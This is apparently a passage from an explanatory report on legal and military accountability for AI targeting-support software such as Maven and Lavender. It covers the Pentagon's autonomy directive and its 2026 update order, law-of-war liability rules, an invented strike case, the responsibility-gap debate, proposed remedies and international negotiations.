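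The directive lets the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a single target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model. A weapon that fired at every vehicle scoring above a commander's threshold of 0.8 would therefore count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval twice. If the threshold stayed the same but a reviewer had to click "approve" for each vehicle, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior approval, even if each click took two seconds.

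A specific group can also break up after a commander approves it as a target. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks, or whether the commander who approved the original group would be responsible for an unlawful attack on one of them.

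### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, that exclusion covers a program that ranks targets on a headquarters screen for someone else to attack.

Some of this software could arguably be included. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions cueing potential targets to operators and prioritising targets they have selected, which is close to what Maven does. The Pentagon's dictionary also says a weapon system includes the related equipment a weapon needs. Software that sends a fire order straight to an artillery battery might therefore count as part of the battery's weapon system, although a program that drafts a campaign plan almost certainly would not. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action belong.

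Including the software would have a limited effect. As part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would still not need the senior approvals, but it would need realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators, and data sources that staff can audit. The audit requirement would matter most for a system like Maven, whose users may not see how old a record is.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-run kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. A missile would then no longer need more scrutiny than the program that chose its target. The new definition would need a limit, though, because software that tracks fuel deliveries also supports the kill chain.

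A broader set of Pentagon principles, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive, does apply to AI that only recommends. Personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. The principles don't specify a review time or who is responsible for a threshold.

### The update ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders still have only the 2023 text.

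A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess a memorandum that places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But its explicit sentence on commanders' accountability covers only free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the rights of Americans, and does not mention foreign civilians whom a strike might kill. The memorandum does require AI to be tested across the national security agencies, including software that only makes recommendations.

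It also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and the guidance issued with it. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian harm before a strike unless the AI was rigorously tested and overseen by trained staff, so it applied directly to decision support.

### What the law of war requires

Changing the directive does not change the law of war. The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its core rules on attacks bind them as customary law. The 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets out individual crimes and command responsibility.

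| Rule | Who has the duty or faces liability | What they must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Those who plan or decide on an attack | No bad intent needed; they must do everything feasible to check that the target is military |
| Precautions | The same people, and those able to stop the attack | No bad intent needed; they must take feasible steps to spare civilians, and cancel if the target proves to be civilian |
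| Proportionality | The same people | Whether the civilian harm they should reasonably have expected was excessive compared with the military advantage |
| Individual war crime | Anyone who commits, orders or knowingly assists it | Usually an intention to attack civilians, or knowledge that the harm will be clearly excessive |
| Command responsibility | A commander with effective control over people who commit crimes | The commander knew or should have known, and failed to prevent or punish the crimes |
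| State responsibility | The state | No separate proof of intent; a breach by its armed forces counts as its own |

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew facing an incoming missile can check less than a staff planning next week's strikes. If attackers are in doubt about whether a school or a house is in military use, the protocol requires them to treat it as civilian.

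Carelessness can breach the first two rules, but it is rarely enough for a war crime. Courts disagree about whether recklessness, which falls between carelessness and intent, is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who recklessly attacked civilians could be guilty. ICC judges have generally required more, such as awareness that the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

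### One strike and five people

In an invented case, an army believes that its enemy stores rockets in a town. Software scores each building for signs of rocket storage, and every building above a set score goes onto a list. One building did hold rockets until last year, but families now shelter there. A strike kills 30 of them. Five people contributed:

- A developer at a software company found that the program made more mistakes when records were over a year old. The company put a warning in the manual, but the screen does not show a record's age.
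- A database keeper received a report that the rockets had gone and left it unread for eight months.
- A colonel lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, which added 40 buildings to the list. Tests had shown that one in four buildings between those scores was a mistake. The shelter scored 0.83.
- An analyst with 96 seconds for the building compared it with the picture on file and passed it. Checking the picture's date would have taken another 30 seconds.
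- A general approved the list. The screen showed the score and an estimate of two civilian deaths, but not the error rate.

| Rule | Who could be liable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and precautions | The general and the colonel | They decided on and planned the attacks, and a quick check was possible |
| Proportionality | The general | Only if the general knew, or should have found out, how unreliable the list was |
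| War crime of attacking civilians | Possibly the colonel | The colonel knew the error rate, but whether that is enough is disputed |
| Command responsibility | Nobody, unless the colonel committed a crime | The general's liability depends on a subordinate's crime |
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces skipped a feasible check |

Lack of time would be a poor excuse here. The target was a building, which cannot move, so the general could have waited for someone to check the date. The excuse would be much stronger if the target were a launcher about to fire.

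Proportionality depends on what the general should have expected. The estimate of two deaths assumes that the building is a rocket store. If there is a one-in-four chance that it is a shelter where 30 people would die, then

expected deaths = 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 30 = 9

The expected military advantage also falls by a quarter. Some lawyers would instead treat uncertainty about the building's use as a matter of verification. Under either approach, the general needs the error rate, which only the colonel has.

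The colonel's position is the hardest to judge. Among the 40 added buildings, about ten would be mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are military is 0.75⁴⁰, or about one in 100,000. The colonel was therefore almost certain to put civilian buildings on the list, without knowing which ones. A prosecutor could call this reckless. The defence would reply that each building was three times as likely to be military as civilian, that every army makes some mistakes, and that the colonel expected reviewers to remove them. The last argument would fail if the colonel knew that reviewers had only 96 seconds. International courts do not appear to have ruled on such a threshold.

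Command responsibility would apply more clearly if the analyst had recognised the families in a new picture and still approved the building as a target. The analyst would then have knowingly helped to attack civilians. The general could be liable for having ignored earlier complaints about the analyst, or for refusing to act after learning what happened. The software is not a subordinate in this sense, because it cannot commit a crime.

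Military discipline covers more conduct than the law of war crimes. American military law, for instance, punishes dereliction of duty, including dereliction through neglect. If the army were American, the keeper, the analyst and both senior officers might therefore face charges, but the developer, as a civilian, would not.

Families would also have little chance in an American civil court. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims over Iran Air Flight 655 against the government and companies that helped build Aegis, because the deaths arose from combat.

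In another version of the case, the file is current, every reviewer has an hour, and the families move in secretly the night before. If nothing suggests they are there, neither the five people nor the state breaks these rules, even though the same 30 people die.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. When a machine learns from data, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, so it can seem unfair to blame them for the result. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow similarly argued that neither the programmer nor the commander could fairly be held responsible for an attack that an autonomous weapon had chosen, and that punishing the weapon would make no sense.

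With decision-support software, a person still approves the attack, so the argument for a responsibility gap has to take another form. In the hypothetical strike, the analyst relied on the database, the general relied on the analyst, and the colonel relied on both to catch mistakes. Each had some reason to think that another person or the software had done the checking. The gap comes from dividing one decision into parts too small to make anyone criminally guilty.

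Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control over the system. The analyst is at obvious risk of this, because the analyst's name is on the approval and the colonel's threshold may not appear in the file.

Supporters of command accountability reply that commanders remain answerable because they chose the system and set the tempo. Commanders could have demanded better tests, added reviewers or struck fewer targets. Officers already answer for units whose individual actions they cannot predict, whether or not those units use an AI system such as Maven.

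Holding commanders responsible for the tempo they choose is a good answer to the claim that nobody can fairly be held to account. A general can lose a command, explain a decision to parliament or face discipline for setting an unsafe tempo. The answer is weaker in criminal law, because choosing a fast tempo is not a war crime without the required knowledge or intent. Sometimes the commander did not make the choice. The Pentagon's leadership made Maven permanent across the armed forces, and Israel's prime minister pressed for more targets. The Rome Statute sets a stricter test for holding civilian superiors liable than for military ones. Civilian superiors must have known of their subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

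The gap in criminal law existed before AI. In 2015 the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

AI can widen this gap because it lets one careless broad decision affect many more strikes, and because a system's good test score gives each person a better excuse for not checking. It could also narrow the gap, because software can keep a far more complete record of who saw what than radio calls can.

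### Proposed remedies

Four proposals would each have made a difference in the invented strike.

| Remedy | Effect on the invented strike | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of decision-support software | Lawyers could have found the problem with old records before anyone used the program | For weapons, yes; for software that only recommends, doubtful |
| Records of what the screen showed, and when | Investigators could tell whether the general saw the error rate | No general public requirement known; a US Senate draft goes part of the way |
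| Minimum review time | The analyst would have had time to check the date | No public example known |
| A named approver for each threshold | The colonel would have had to sign for the 0.8 and the tests behind it | For limits on expected civilian deaths, in some forces; for software scores, no public example known |

The First Additional Protocol already requires its members to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A program that changes how an army chooses targets could count as part of a method, but the protocol does not mention software, and each state conducts its own reviews. A single review would not be enough, because developers retrain models and commanders change thresholds.

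The most detailed American proposal concerns records. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee approved rules in June that would write the directive's review process into law. Systems covered by the directive would have to allow human supervision and intervention, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban using these technologies for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

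Records of the software's logic would not necessarily show what a general saw. For example, the program might store a picture's date without showing it on the general's screen. To assess the general's decision, investigators would need a copy of the display and a record of how long it stayed open and any alerts the general dismissed.

Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that Congress's efforts still leave important gaps in protecting civilians. The draft would require the Pentagon's testing office to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The Arms Control Association reports that the House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the whole defence bill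 on 8 December. The June provisions may have changed in those negotiations, and they have no legal force until the bill becomes law.

A minimum review time would improve the checks on targets but also slow a campaign. With 20 reviewers always on duty, a minimum of 30 minutes per target would limit a headquarters to 960 targets a day, slightly fewer than American forces reportedly struck on the first day in Iran. The same minimum would not work for all targets, because 30 minutes is far too long for an incoming missile, but armies could set different times for fixed buildings, vehicles and air defence. A reviewer could still leave a file open for half an hour without reading it, so the rule would work better alongside a list of required checks.

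Naming an approver for each threshold would take the least time, since one signature covers many targets. Armies already do something similar when they require a more senior officer to approve strikes expected to kill more civilians. Israel's orders in Gaza worked this way, and they also show the method's weakness, which is that it identifies who accepted a risk without making the risk acceptable.

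None of these remedies would compensate families when everyone had acted reasonably. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons without proof that any individual was guilty. Governments sometimes pay voluntarily, as when the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Extending Crootof's idea to decision-support systems would give a state a financial reason to correct its databases, but the state would first have to agree to such a rule.

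### International rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026, but as of March that year international forums still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

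A group of government experts has met on the subject since 2016 and was still discussing draft text in 2025, according to Just Security. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

The experts' drafts probably don't cover decision support, because they describe weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. Lavender and Maven leave the attack to people, so neither fits that description, however short the human review. Drafters could cover them by setting standards for human approval, such as the information a person must see. This would be harder to negotiate, because armies would have to reveal more about how they choose targets.

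Broader agreements on military AI cover decision support, but they are voluntary. The United States launched a political declaration in 2023 that explicitly includes decision support, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Those states commit to making military AI auditable and training its users about automation bias, but the declaration provides for no inspections or penalties. The European Union's AI Act is binding but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

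Enforcement of the existing law is also uneven. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the ICC. The court can consider crimes in Gaza because it accepts Palestine as a member, but it has no equivalent basis for investigating the school strike in Minab unless Iran accepts its jurisdiction. Otherwise, prosecutions would depend mainly on American military courts, or on another country's courts if that country detained a suspect.
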